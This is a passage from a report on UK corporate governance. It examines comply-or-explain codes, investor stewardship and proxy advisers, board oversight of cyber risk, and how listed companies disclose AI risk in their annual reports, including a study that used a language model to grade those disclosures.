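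Other critics say some investors are stricter and treat any departure from a code as a breach, whatever the company's explanation. When Marks and Spencer combined the roles of chair and chief executive in 2008, the head of Legal & General Investment Management, a large shareholder, objected that the retailer should not be explaining but "should be complying."

These accounts disagree about when investors object, but both give a board reason to comply with every provision, because full compliance avoids trouble now and protects the directors if results fall later. By Reddy's figures, 50% of FTSE 350 companies complied with every provision in 2011 and 66% in 2017. *Thirty Years and Done* (Cheffins and Reddy, 2022) cites a 2019 survey that put the figure at 73%. Some of these companies presumably complied because the provisions suited them, so the rise doesn't measure investor pressure alone.

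Investors who check only for compliance can miss the problem a provision was meant to prevent. In 2003 the financial regulator identified the dominance of the Royal Bank of Scotland's chief executive as a risk. The bank, which failed in 2008, kept reporting, accurately, that it had a separate chair, but it did not discuss how it had dealt with the risk.

### Why they rarely act earlier

The British pension funds and insurers on which the Cadbury Committee relied owned 52% of UK listed companies in 1990 and just over 4% in 2020, according to Guy Jubb's article *From principles to prosperity* for the UK's Institute of Directors. Jubb used to run governance at the fund manager Standard Life Investments. Much of the ownership has passed to index funds, which buy the shares in a stock market index and so hold thousands of companies. An index fund cannot simply sell its shares in a badly governed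 company, so it should have a reason to press for improvement. But Jubb thinks these funds have too few resources to engage effectively.

The staff numbers support this. Tilba, Wilson and colleagues, in *The Influence of the UK Stewardship Code 2020 on practice and reporting*, surveyed asset managers, which invest money for pension funds and other clients. They counted the staff who spent at least half their time on stewardship, meaning monitoring companies, talking to them and voting:

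| Assets the firm manages | Average stewardship staff |
|---|---|
| Over £250bn | 22 |
| £50bn to £250bn | 20 |
| Under £50bn | 4 |

One large asset manager told the researchers that it had 2,500 companies on its engagement list in 2021. If a team of 22 covered them all, each person would have about 114 companies and roughly two working days a year for each. According to Reddy, the average FTSE 350 annual report in 2017 was 170 pages long, including 104 pages of narrative. Reading the narrative properly could take up much of the two days before anyone had spoken to the company.

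Investors also lack a financial reason to hire many more people. Suppose a manager whose clients own 2% of a company spends £100,000 persuading it to test its AI systems properly, and this saves the company £2m. The manager's clients gain £40,000, while the other shareholders gain £1.96m without paying anything. Shareholders as a whole gain far more than the campaign cost, but each of them would have done better if somebody else had paid for it.

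Managers can share the cost by acting together, and 80% of those surveyed had collaborated with other investors to escalate a concern in the previous one to two years. But nearly half of the managers interviewed had reservations about collaborating. Some feared breaking rules on investors who act in concert, some did not want to antagonise companies, and some did not want to give their research to competitors.

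### Proxy advisers

Many investors save time by using proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. These firms are also short of time because companies hold their annual meetings in the same few months. Reddy, citing the legal scholar Marc Moore among others, writes that proxy advisers rarely consider a company's circumstances or fully accept its explanation.

Proxy advisers therefore apply standard rules. In 2018 Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the largest advisers, had a policy of recommending that shareholders object whenever a company combined the roles of chair and chief executive. Its rival Glass Lewis also favoured separating the roles, but did not automatically recommend a vote against the director responsible if the board had a senior independent director.

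It is harder to establish how closely investors follow this advice. In the survey by Tilba and colleagues, 89% of managers said they had their own voting policy, and only 14% outsourced voting completely. Yet interviewees thought votes matched the service provider's recommendation about nine times out of ten. This does not prove that managers copy the advice, because most resolutions are routine and an independent investor would support them too. In the American research that Reddy reviews, one study found that mutual funds advised by ISS consistently voted as it recommended, while another suggested that funds used its advice as one input into their own evaluation.

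A proxy adviser can worry a board even if only a modest share of investors follow its recommendations. If a company expects the adviser to recommend voting against a director over a departure from the code, complying may be easier than persuading dozens of investors to read its reasons for departing.

### What the Stewardship Code changed

The FRC has tried to make investors more active through a second voluntary code, the Stewardship Code, first published in 2010. Investors who sign up report on how they monitor companies, engage with them and vote. In 2018 John Kingman reviewed the FRC for the government and judged this code well-intentioned but ineffective, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. He said abolishing it should be seriously considered if it remained a "driver of boilerplate reporting", according to Mondaq's *FRC publishes final report of the Kingman review*.

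The FRC then rewrote the code, asking signatories to report what they had done and achieved as well as their policies. It commissioned the study by Tilba and colleagues to find out whether the new code had changed anything. According to the pensions publication IPE, the researchers surveyed 51 asset managers and four asset owners, such as pension funds, without naming them. They also conducted interviews.

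Of the managers, 61% thought the new code had improved engagement with companies moderately, and 16% very much. The rest saw no change. FM magazine's *The revised UK Stewardship Code's effect on teams and resourcing* reports that 96% of respondents had enlarged their stewardship teams since the revision. Interviewees also described committees and senior appointments that gave these teams more influence over investment decisions.

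The changes in staffing and structure are probably real, but clients were also demanding more responsible investment at the time, so the code caused only part of them. The evidence on engagement is weaker because everyone in the study had applied to sign the code and was waiting for the FRC's decision. The managers were also judging their own work, and some admitted that they found it hard to tell whether engagement had succeeded or whether they had caused the success.

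A lighter version of the UK Stewardship Code took effect in January 2026. Signatories now have to submit their policies only every four years, and proxy advisers have separate principles, according to CMS's *New UK Stewardship Code Published*. The code has nearly 300 signatories, who manage about £50 trillion. No existing signatory will lose its place after applying in 2026, which the law firm Burges Salmon (2025) describes as a transition year, so these investors risk little by submitting a weak report this year.

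### Private pressure and the regulator's appeal

Defenders of the system can reply that investors often raise concerns in private, which neither annual reports nor voting records would show. In the survey, 90% of managers had written letters to companies to escalate a concern, while 30% had put forward a shareholder resolution and 5% had called for a shareholder meeting. One small manager described four levels of engagement, starting with a conversation around the annual meeting and ending with a fixed deadline for change.

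Private engagement is a good reason not to equate investors' silence with indifference, but it does little to account for the quality of companies' explanations. If investors had been privately pressing for better explanations, those explanations should have become more specific, but Shrives and Brennan found no such improvement between 2004/5 and 2011/12. Investors may have been pressing companies on other issues. The managers in the later survey prioritised climate change, governance, diversity and biodiversity.

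When the FRC published its latest guidance in March 2026, it told investors and their proxy advisers that a well-reasoned departure from the code "is not a red flag" (FRC, 2026). This may reassure investors who already want to use their judgement, but it does not give them more staff or fewer companies to cover, and the FRC cannot make a proxy adviser abandon a standard rule.

### Proposals to replace comply or explain

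Jubb once supported "comply or explain" but now thinks it is past its "sell-by date". He thinks few companies will depart from any of the UK code's 41 provisions, because doing so risks angering shareholders and the media. He wants future codes to use "apply and explain", with auditors checking that the explanations are fair.

South Africa's experience suggests that the change would not be enough, since every large company in Janse van Vuuren's study said it applied King IV's principles. The audits Jubb proposes might help with false statements, but auditors would find it much harder to object to vague ones.

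Reddy proposed a code made up entirely of principles. Cheffins and Reddy later argued for abolishing the code and having the listing rules require companies to discuss some of the same topics. They think the provisions that mattered are now normal practice, and that companies bear the cost of arrangements that don't suit them. These proposals might reduce box-ticking, but shareholders' small teams would still have to judge what companies wrote, now without a list of provisions to compare it against. MacNeil and Li thought the benefits of the code's flexibility were overstated and suggested building it into company law.

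### Shareholders and AI

Large investors have taken up AI quickly. For *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), the consultancy Sodali reviewed the voting guidelines, position papers and engagement practices of 65 major investment managers. Of these, 26 set out explicit expectations for AI governance, and another 15 described engaging with companies about it. Sodali advises companies on such matters and benefits if boards feel they are falling behind, but the counts are evidence that many managers now regard AI as a subject for boards.

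According to Sodali, these investors want directors with the skills to oversee AI and a board structure that lets them do it. They also want a formal, board-endorsed policy on ethics and responsible use. They expect the company to consider AI in its strategy and risk management, not only in cybersecurity, and to show in its annual report how these fit together.

An investor with thousands of holdings can easily check whether a company has a policy or which committee is responsible. It would take far longer to find out whether the policy affects which systems the company uses, or whether anyone acts on the test results. If investors treat AI as they have treated the rest of the code, companies will probably adopt the arrangements that are easy to check within a few years. They have been slow to do so. Only four of the 30 largest companies listed in London wrote anything about their directors'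 AI skills.

Shareholders can also propose resolutions. None on AI had passed by August 2026, although Sodali found that they received nearly double the support of comparable environmental, social and governance resolutions. That support could be low, since if the others received 10%, those on AI would have received less than 20%. A defeated resolution can still have some effect at a company that follows the UK code, which expects the company to respond when at least 20% of votes go against the board.

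Voting against a director is a more personal sanction, and in the 2021 survey 70% of managers had opposed a director's re-election to escalate a concern of some kind. Sodali expects AI governance to matter more in voting decisions in coming seasons. But an expectation in a manager's guidelines puts little pressure on any one director unless the manager also says which failures would lead it to vote against them. ISS's rule on combining the top two jobs worked partly because every board knew in advance what would trigger it.

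Only shareholders can vote on directors and pay. Cheffins and Reddy expect them to protect employees, customers or the public where doing so improves profits, but doubt that they will go much further when it costs money. The 2026 Stewardship Code may reinforce this, because the FRC removed "the environment and society" from its definition of stewardship. Grogan-Fenn (2025) reports that the change drew criticism.

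A lender whose credit model wrongly refuses sound applicants could still report good results. Investors who question a board only after poor results would have no reason to ask about the model, and the refused applicants have no vote on the board.

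## What happened when boards were asked to oversee cyber and data risk?

Boards of large British companies now treat cyber risk as one of the most serious they face, which few did in 2013. The companies' defences have improved less evenly. Most have a strategy and a plan for responding to an attack, but many do not test the plan. A good number added protections only after a data law with penalties came into force. Cyber risk is the nearest precedent for AI because it is technical and changes quickly, and because boards were asked to oversee it largely through guidance.

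### Five health checks, 2013 to 2018

The UK government surveyed FTSE 350 companies five times between 2013 and 2018 about how their boards handled cyber risk. In the first survey, 25% said their board ranked it among the company's top risks. The figure rose to 54% in 2017 and 72% in 2018, according to the *FTSE 350 Cyber Governance Health Check 2018* (2019). Part of the 2018 increase may come from a change in the question. The government had previously asked whether cyber was a top or group-level risk, but in 2018 it used a five-point scale and counted the two highest ratings.

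Boards also spent more time on cyber risk. The UK government's *FTSE 350 Cyber Governance Health Check Report 2017* (2017) found that 33% of companies decided on cyber investment at board level, up from 8% in 2014. But 68% said their board had received no training in dealing with a cyber incident. More than a quarter of companies with a response plan gave the board no role in it.

The 2018 survey makes it possible to compare what companies had on paper with what they did about it:

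| On paper | In practice |
|---|---|
| 96% had a cyber security strategy | 46% had a dedicated budget for it |
| 95% had a plan for responding to an incident | 57% tested the plan regularly |
| 60% had agreed and written down how much cyber risk they would accept | 33% had also told all relevant staff |
| 73% recognised risks from their suppliers | 23% recognised risks from companies further down the supply chain |

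A board cannot know whether an untested plan will help in a crisis. Only about a quarter of companies used outside auditors to check their plans, and one board in five had rehearsed a cyber attack in the past year. Boards' knowledge also lagged behind their concern, with only 12% of companies giving their board full marks for understanding which information and systems were critical to the business.

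These figures probably make the FTSE 350 look better than it is. Participation was voluntary and fell from 218 companies in 2013 to 94 in 2018, so some of the improvement could come from less interested companies dropping out. In 2017 most respondents were non-executive directors, typically audit committee chairs, who were in effect assessing their own boards.

### What a law with penalties added

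The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, a few months before the last of these surveys. It requires companies to protect personal data with "appropriate" measures and, like the broad principles in a code, leaves them to decide what is appropriate. But a company that breaks the regulation can face a large fine.

In the 2018 survey of 94 companies, 77% said their board had discussed and managed cyber risk more since the regulation arrived, and 41% of all companies had strengthened their security because of it. So more than a third had more board discussion but attributed no new security measures to the regulation. Companies that added measures were slightly more likely to test their crisis plans regularly (62%, against 55% of those that had changed nothing), but that gap is too small to mean much in a survey this size.

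The law and the guidance applied at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Nearly three-quarters of companies said they used government advice on cyber risk. Companies may also credit a law more readily than guidance, because a law gives managers a simple reason to ask for money. Even so, the GDPR result is better evidence that controls changed than the rise in concern is, because companies reported taking specific action in response to the law.

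### The Cyber Governance Code of Practice

In April 2025 the government published the Cyber Governance Code of Practice for the boards of medium and large organisations. It sets out actions for directors on cyber risk under five headings: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning and response, and assurance. The code is voluntary and, unlike the UK Corporate Governance Code, has no "comply or explain" duty, so companies do not have to report whether they follow it.

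The code has some indirect force. The FRC notes in guidance on cyber risk and the new controls declaration that the data protection regulator expects organisations holding personal data to have carried out the code's actions. A company that ignored them and then lost its customers' data would presumably have to explain why to the regulator.

Few businesses had heard of the code in its first months. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the official annual survey by the technology and interior ministries, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. When interviewers named the code, 16% of businesses recognised it. The share was 32% among medium-sized businesses and 51% among large ones (250 or more employees). These figures may be too high, because more businesses (22%) recognised a software security code that was a month newer and aimed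 at technology suppliers, which suggests that some people said yes to any plausible name.

Among businesses that had heard of at least one government cyber scheme, 46% had done nothing in response, up from 39% a year earlier. 38% had made at least one change, most often a technical one, and only 11% had changed their governance.

### What moved in the latest survey

The share of businesses with a board member responsible for cyber security fell from 38% in 2021 to 27% in the previous survey, then rose to 31% in the latest survey (68% among large businesses). The law firm Slaughter and May suggested in *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey* that the decline may have been harmless, because boards had come to see cyber security as a matter for every director. If so, the recent rise is not clearly an improvement.

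The measures of what businesses did about security moved in different directions:

| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Board member responsible for cyber security, all businesses | 27% | 31% |
| Cyber risk assessment, all businesses | 29% | 30% |
| Staff training or awareness work, all businesses | 19% | 19% |
| Cyber risk assessment, small businesses | 48% | 41% |
| Formal cyber security policy, small businesses | 59% | 52% |
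| Two-factor login, micro businesses | 35% | 43% |
| Cyber Essentials certificate, all businesses | 3% | 5% |
| Cyber Essentials certificate, large businesses | 21% | 35% |

Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for basic technical protections. Its growth among large businesses is the best sign in the survey that controls improved, because a business can't get the certificate just by stating its intentions. The new code is unlikely to be the main cause, because it was only a few months old and only about half of large businesses had heard of it. Interviewees more often mentioned the publicised attacks on retailers, which had led directors and chief executives to ask questions.

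Some interviewees doubted that this attention had any effect. An employee of a small professional firm said its leaders "just want to tell clients we are secure." Among medium-sized businesses, the share updating senior managers on cyber security at least once a year fell from 78% to 70%, even while attacks were in the news.

The survey covers businesses of all sizes, most of them very small and few listed, so it is a weak guide to companies under the UK Corporate Governance Code. Its results for large businesses rest on only 155 respondents, and fewer for some questions. The survey is more useful for showing that a board can take on responsibility for a risk in a year when routine precautions barely change.

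### What the regulator's figures count

The FRC has reviewed what listed companies write about cyber risk since 2023. In its November 2025 review, 85 of 100 companies listed cyber security as a principal risk, and another 12 included it within a broader operational risk. In the same sample, 66% described how the board or its committees were involved in monitoring or reducing cyber risk.

The 85% measures what companies consider important enough to name. The 66% measures how many described some form of oversight, such as regular updates from managers, an annual audit committee review or a training session for directors. Neither figure measures whether a company's defences work, how many attacks succeeded, or whether a board ever rejected a manager's proposal or paid for a better one. The 66% could include a board that receives a routine presentation twice a year, but would leave out one that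 oversees cyber risk closely without writing about it.

The same review gives some evidence of the arrangements behind these descriptions. A fifth of companies reported that the board had access to cyber expertise, usually through a director with relevant experience. Twelve had a steering committee or working group on cyber security or technology, and one had a board committee for data and technology. All 100 said they had reviewed their risk management and internal controls in general, but 46 gave no further details and 40 did not report the outcome.

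The reviewers picked out the drinks company Diageo as a good example. The company reported that its audit committee receives cyber reports every six months and that outside specialists assess the security programme every one to two years. The passage describes the process specifically but leaves out what the specialists found. The kitchen supplier Howdens gave readers more to check. It reported that its information security had been certified under the international standard ISO 27001, and that it had suffered no significant breach that year or in the previous three.

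Readers will learn less about cyber risk from the new declaration on material controls than they might hope. The FRC expects many companies to count cyber security among their material controls, but, as with any other control, a company has to describe a breach only if it reveals a failure that remained on the balance sheet date. The FRC also tells companies to leave out technical details, which is reasonable because attackers can read annual reports too.

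### Do expert boards have fewer breaches?

It is hard to tell from the evidence whether boards with technical knowledge suffer fewer breaches. In the UK government's 2018 survey, 72% of boards that received reports directly from their company's head of information security rated their cyber information as comprehensive, compared with 47% of other boards. The government pointed out that the cause could run either way, since a board that already understands the subject is more likely to ask for direct reports.

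Better information may not mean fewer breaches. In that survey, 11% of companies had suffered a major incident in the past year, and they had no characteristics in common. These were only about ten companies, so the survey could have missed even a strong effect of good governance.

Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2016) studied American companies in *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* and found that those with a technology committee on the board were more likely to report a breach in a given year than those without one. Recently formed committees accounted for this link, which faded as committees became established. When outsiders broke into a company's systems, its share price fell less if it had a committee.

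One explanation is that companies set up committees because they already face more attacks or have just had one. Another is that better oversight uncovers breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, if two retailers each suffer ten intrusions in a year, one with a committee that paid for good monitoring might find eight, while the other finds three. The second retailer would look safer in a comparison of their records, even though it missed seven intrusions.

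The official survey has the same weakness, because it counts only breaches that businesses notice and are willing to report. Of large businesses, 69% identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses are also more than twice as likely to have a board member responsible for cyber security. But they attract more attacks and probably notice more of them, so these figures don't show that appointing such a director leads to more breaches.

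The effect in the American study may have faded because new committees first uncovered old problems and then helped to fix them, or because the companies had been through a bad period that ended by itself. The smaller fall in share prices shows that investors were more confident in companies with a committee, but it doesn't show that the breach did less damage.

### Denmark's data-ethics statements

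Danish company law takes a comply-or-explain approach to data ethics. For financial years from 2021, section 99d of the Danish Financial Statements Act requires large companies to describe their data ethics policy and their work on it in the management's part of the annual report. A company without a policy must explain why. The duty covers large private companies as well as listed ones, whereas the listing rules behind the UK Corporate Governance Code and the JSE's rules on the King Code apply only to listed companies.

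The law requires companies to report but sets no standard that a policy has to meet. A company could comply with a paragraph promising to treat data responsibly, and no outsider has to check whether staff act on the promise. A company that sells its customers' data could also comply by saying so, and that disclosure would be useful to the customers.

It is unclear whether the law has changed what Danish companies do with data. The statements alone cannot show this, because there are none from before the duty began to compare them with. GDPR had also forced companies to review their handling of personal data three years earlier, which makes the two laws' effects hard to separate. A study would have to look for changes outside the reports, such as projects that companies dropped on ethical grounds, or compare companies just above and just below the size at which the duty applies.

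### How far the comparison with AI holds

Boards depend on specialists for AI risk much as they do for cyber risk. Only 53% of companies in the 2018 survey rated the cyber information their board received as comprehensive, and the audit firms that helped run the survey thought some boards did not get data in a form they could use. Directors asking about an AI model's error rate will face the same difficulty. Suppliers are also a source of both risks. In the latest official survey, only 48% of large businesses reviewed the cyber risks posed by their immediate suppliers, and many companies will buy their AI systems from other firms.

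Cyber security and AI risk management have begun to overlap. DSIT and the Home Office found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had cyber security practices for managing its risks. The question was only about security, so the figure doesn't cover errors or unfair decisions.

The most important difference from AI risk is that breaches can usually be counted, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't. Once a company discovers an intrusion, it has a date and a list of affected files, and the law often requires it to report the breach. Under GDPR, a company must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Still, only 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the company. But many of these incidents were minor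 phishing attempts, and the serious cases leave a record that regulators, insurers and researchers can use.

Most AI failures leave no such record. A lender may never discover which creditworthy applicants its model refused, and if it does, usually no law requires it to report the mistakes. The reporting effect would be stronger for AI than for cyber risk, because a company that never tests its model for unfair refusals could honestly report that it had found none.

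Companies also have a better excuse for saying little about cyber risk than about AI risk. Publishing firewall details helps attackers, while publishing how often a credit model wrongly refuses people mostly helps applicants and the company's critics. Companies need to protect some details of AI systems, such as how to get around a fraud detector, but they could report test results without revealing those details.

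## What do companies' reports show about how they manage AI risk?

Many companies now name AI as a risk in their annual reports, but few write enough about it for a reader to tell whether they control it. The share of UK reports discussing AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only about one in ten of those 2025 reports covered AI risk mainly in passages that set out a specific risk and a concrete response to it. There is much less evidence about what companies do in practice, such as whether they test their AI systems or keep a list of them.

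### How two researchers read 9,821 reports

The largest UK study, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026), used a language model to sort what companies had written about AI in 9,821 annual reports. The reports were published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 companies incorporated and listed in the UK. The UK government's AI Security Institute paid for the work.

A keyword search picked out passages containing terms such as "machine learning" or "chatbot", along with the paragraphs around them. This left 24,189 passages. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then classified them in two stages.

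In the first stage, the model labelled each passage by topic: the company's own use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, a harm that AI had already caused, or AI in general. A passage could have several labels. The risk label applied only if the passage attributed a possible loss or harm to AI, so a sentence about AI near a list of unrelated risks did not qualify. The model also discarded false matches, such as water companies using "ML" for megalitres.

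In the second stage, it sorted the risk passages into ten categories, such as cybersecurity and effects on the workforce, and gave each passage one of three grades:

| Grade | What the passage contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Nothing particular to the company | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" |
| Moderate | An area of risk, but no account of how it arises or what the company does about it | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" |
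| Substantive | A specific mechanism, plus concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | Setting aside £5m to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date |

Even the top grade is a modest standard. The model's instructions give another example of a substantive passage, in which a lender requires a person to review every AI credit decision above £50,000. That is a real control, but it would not help a freelancer who was wrongly refused a £5,000 loan because the lender's model had drifted.

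To check the method, the researchers compared the model's labels with one person's labels for 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found 97% of the passages the person had labelled as AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as AI risk were correct. The count of reports that mention AI risk may therefore be slightly too high. The model's sorting of passages into ten risk categories is less reliable, because its choices and the person's overlapped by only about a third on average.

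The validation has other weaknesses. The same person settled each disagreement after seeing the model's answer, which probably raised agreement. All the passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers don't report how often the person and the model agreed on the three grades, on which their most important finding depends. They describe the grades as approximate.

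### Many mentions, few details

The table shows how the share of reports that mention AI risk has grown, and how many of all reports were substantive about it:

| Year of publication | Any mention of AI risk | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

In 2025 the researchers processed 1,561 reports and found AI risk in 643 of them. The model graded 67 as substantive (10.4%), about 505 as moderate (78.5%) and about 71 as boilerplate (11.0%). Most companies that mention AI risk identify an area of risk, such as regulation or unreliable output, but don't say what they are doing about it.

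When the project launched in April 2026, Sutton said that mentions had become more generic as they became more frequent, according to *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?*, a summary by the lawyer Tom Whittaker. The paper published that October supports the milder conclusion that detailed disclosure has grown at roughly the same rate as vague disclosure since 2023. About 10% of the reports that mention AI risk have been substantive over that period. The proportion was higher in some earlier years, but very few reports mentioned AI risk then.

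The 4.3% figure probably understates how many companies disclose something useful. Each report received the most common grade among its risk passages. If a bank described one well-controlled system in detail and wrote three vague sentences about regulation, its report would count as moderate. The 4.3% is also a share of all reports, including those of investment funds, which make up 292 of the 1,362 companies and may have few AI systems of their own to describe.

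Companies reported almost no harm from AI. The model tagged passages as describing harm in only seven of the 9,821 reports, and when the researchers read these passages, they found real incidents in four reports. The model may have missed others, and the validation could not test this because none of its 474 passages described a real harm. But the count is probably low mainly because companies do not use annual reports to disclose AI incidents, as Jaworski and Sutton also conclude, and no code requires them to.

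Only 19.2% of the 2025 reports included any information about who supplied the company's AI. Microsoft was named most often, in 98 reports, and another 65 reports mentioned an outside provider without naming it. Investors could not tell from these reports how many companies would be harmed if one supplier's model failed.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Companies may describe any new risk cautiously in their annual reports. Boards may not have detailed information to publish. Companies may mention AI mainly to show investors and regulators that they are aware of it, or may fear that specific statements will create legal liability. A code that demanded more detail could help where companies know more than they publish, but not where boards have never asked for the information. Jaworski and Sutton think the UK's new declaration on material controls might prompt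 more concrete statements, though probably only about controls that fail.

### The gap between the Main Market and AIM

Comparing companies on London's Main Market with those on its junior market, AIM, might show the effect of the UK code, because only Main Market companies have to report against it. Jaworski and Sutton found AI risk in 57.8% of the 2025 reports from the Main Market, but in only 6.4% of those from AIM. UK companies on both markets have a similar duty under company law to describe their principal risks. The code may therefore explain the gap, but this comparison doesn't establish that it does.

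The figures for groups within the Main Market suggest otherwise. The FTSE 100 is part of the FTSE 350, which is part of the Main Market, so it is possible to calculate the rates for the smaller Main Market companies by subtraction:

| Group, 2025 | AI risk | Company uses AI | Any mention of AI | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTSE 100 | 68.6% | 79.8% | 84.8% | 223 |
| FTSE 350 | 63.0% | 61.2% | 82.8% | 606 |
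| All Main Market | 57.8% | 55.6% | 77.5% | 703 |
| Main Market outside the FTSE 350 (calculated) | about 25% | about 21% | about 44% | 97 |
| AIM | 6.4% | 30.4% | 36.8% | 171 |

The same code covers the largest and the smallest Main Market companies, yet the rate falls from 68.6% in the FTSE 100 to about 25% outside the FTSE 350. The gap with AIM shrinks from 51 percentage points to about 19 if we compare AIM only with these smaller companies. Larger companies have more staff to write reports, more investors asking questions and probably more AI systems. AIM companies are typically smaller still, so size could explain some of the remaining gap too.

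The code might still explain part of the difference. AIM companies described using AI more often than the smaller Main Market companies did, but mentioned its risks only about a quarter as often. However, the Main Market group may include many investment funds, which can mention AI as a threat to the companies they own without using it themselves. The two markets may also have different mixes of industries, and in 2025 AI risk appeared in 47% of finance reports but only 20% of energy reports.

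Most AIM reports are also missing from the data. The commercial database that supplied most of the reports covers about 95% of FTSE 350 companies but only about 28% of AIM companies. The researchers filled some gaps from Companies House, the public register, but the AIM rate of 6.4% still rests on 11 reports out of 171. Nobody knows whether the missing companies write more or less about AI risk. If the database mostly holds the larger AIM companies, the true rate could be lower.

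The Main Market figure is uncertain too. The comparison leaves out 676 of the 2025 reports because the database did not assign them a market. When the researchers assigned most of these to the Main Market, its rate fell to 46.9%. They also had not tested the model on AIM reports.

AIM Rule 26 requires AIM companies to state on their websites which recognised governance code they apply, often the Quoted Companies Alliance's, and how they apply it. The comparison is therefore between companies under two sets of governance rules, and their listing requirements also differ.

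The timing is another reason not to credit the code. Main Market companies reported against it throughout the period, but only 4.8% of all reports mentioned AI risk in 2022. The share rose sharply in 2023 and 2024, after the release of ChatGPT, although the code had no new wording on AI. A better test would compare Main Market and AIM companies of similar size and industry, or follow companies that moved between the two markets. Either test would still measure only how the code affects what companies write, not how they run their AI systems.

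### What the largest companies disclose

The accountancy firm Deloitte (2026) surveyed the latest annual reports of 75 FTSE 100 companies and found that 96% mentioned AI. Jaworski and Sutton's figure for the FTSE 100 in 2025 is lower, at 84.8%, partly because they counted documents rather than companies, and when a company files its report in several parts, one part may not mention AI.

Deloitte found a larger change in what companies wrote about their boards. In 2026, 80% discussed AI in their governance disclosures, up from 62% a year earlier, and more of them named a committee, usually audit or risk, as responsible for particular AI topics. Boards have evidently started assigning AI oversight to committees, though this evidence comes only from companies' own reports.

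These companies mostly described risks that other people create. Those that listed AI as a risk overwhelmingly linked it to cybersecurity, particularly to attackers who use AI, while a smaller proportion linked it to data security and compliance. An earlier Deloitte survey found that the number of companies mentioning AI in their risk reporting had risen from 11 to 68 in a year, according to Jo Malvern, who edits an accountancy magazine. But investors can't learn how a bank checks its own credit model from a warning that criminals will use AI to impersonate its customers.

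Deloitte also looked at how 50 FTSE 350 companies reported on their controls in their first year under the 2024 code. Half concluded that their risk management and internal controls were effective. Another 20% confirmed only that their systems were in line with the FRC's guidance, not whether they worked. Only 16% clearly separated the board's monitoring during the year from its annual review. Companies that report this unclearly on controls they have had for decades are unlikely to report more clearly on AI.

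For the largest companies in Europe, the best comparison over time is FTI Consulting, Trinity College Dublin and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Decoding AI Disclosure 2025* (2025). The researchers searched the reports of the 50 companies in the STOXX Europe 50 index for evidence in ten categories and repeated the exercise a year later. The number of companies that disclosed each item rose almost everywhere:

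| What the company disclosed | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI policy or set of principles | 19 | 28 |
| Some board oversight of AI | 23 | 34 |
| A director with AI skills | 10 | 20 |
| AI training for the board | 4 | 14 |
| How it manages AI risks | 20 | 32 |
| Any figure or target related to AI | 13 | 34 |
| An internal or external audit of AI | 3 | 5 |

Some of these categories are easy to qualify for. A company counted as having board oversight if its report showed that a committee had discussed AI or that one director had AI skills. At Vinci, a French construction group, directors assessed their own skills in digital technology, AI and cybersecurity as a single category.

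The figures that companies published mostly measured how much AI they used and what they gained from it. The Spanish bank Santander reported that its developers delivered software 25% faster, and the insurer AXA reported that more than 13,000 employees had completed AI training. At the drug company Novartis, the chief executive's bonus depended partly on AI goals for new molecules, a new drug target and better trial designs. None of these examples measures errors or complaints.

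Audits could provide stronger evidence because auditors examine more than the report. Only five of the 50 companies mentioned one, and the researchers found that most audits checked whether procedures existed, not whether the models worked as intended or avoided bias. GSK's first audit, for example, mainly examined how well the company had embedded its AI governance framework. Siemens went further by assessing how trustworthy particular applications were, including some used in human resources. The published description covers what the audit examined but not what it found.

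These 50 companies are also unusually large. *The Current State of Board AI Policies and Oversight in Europe* (2025), by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, found AI policies at 14% of large companies in Norway, 10% in Sweden, 9% in Denmark and none in Finland. Large Danish companies have had to report on data ethics since 2021, but that duty does not seem to have led many of them to publish an AI policy.

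Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that brings together companies and researchers, reached a similar view from a different sample. In *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others. They found evidence that the board or one of its committees discussed AI at 58% of the companies, with little difference between the two groups. They also concluded that companies did not formally disclose the risks of specific AI models and reported no quantitative metrics. The European study did find 34 companies that published figures, but it accepted any number connected with AI, including how many employees had attended a course.

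### The same rise without a code

American companies have no comply-or-explain code, which makes them a useful contrast. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 US-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI in the risk factors section rose from 4% for the 2020 reporting year to 43% for 2024.

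Companies publish most reports the year after the one they cover, so these figures correspond roughly to the UK's 4.2% in 2021 and 41.2% in 2025. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because the American one counted keywords in one section while the British one used a model to judge whether companies were describing a risk. Still, AI risk reporting can clearly rise sharply without a governance code.

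The largest companies show the same pattern. The Conference Board (2025), a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing an AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% by August 2025. A later count put the 2025 figure at 83% (PR Newswire, *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, 2026). Only 2.7% of these companies' directors had disclosed AI expertise, up from 1.5% in 2021.

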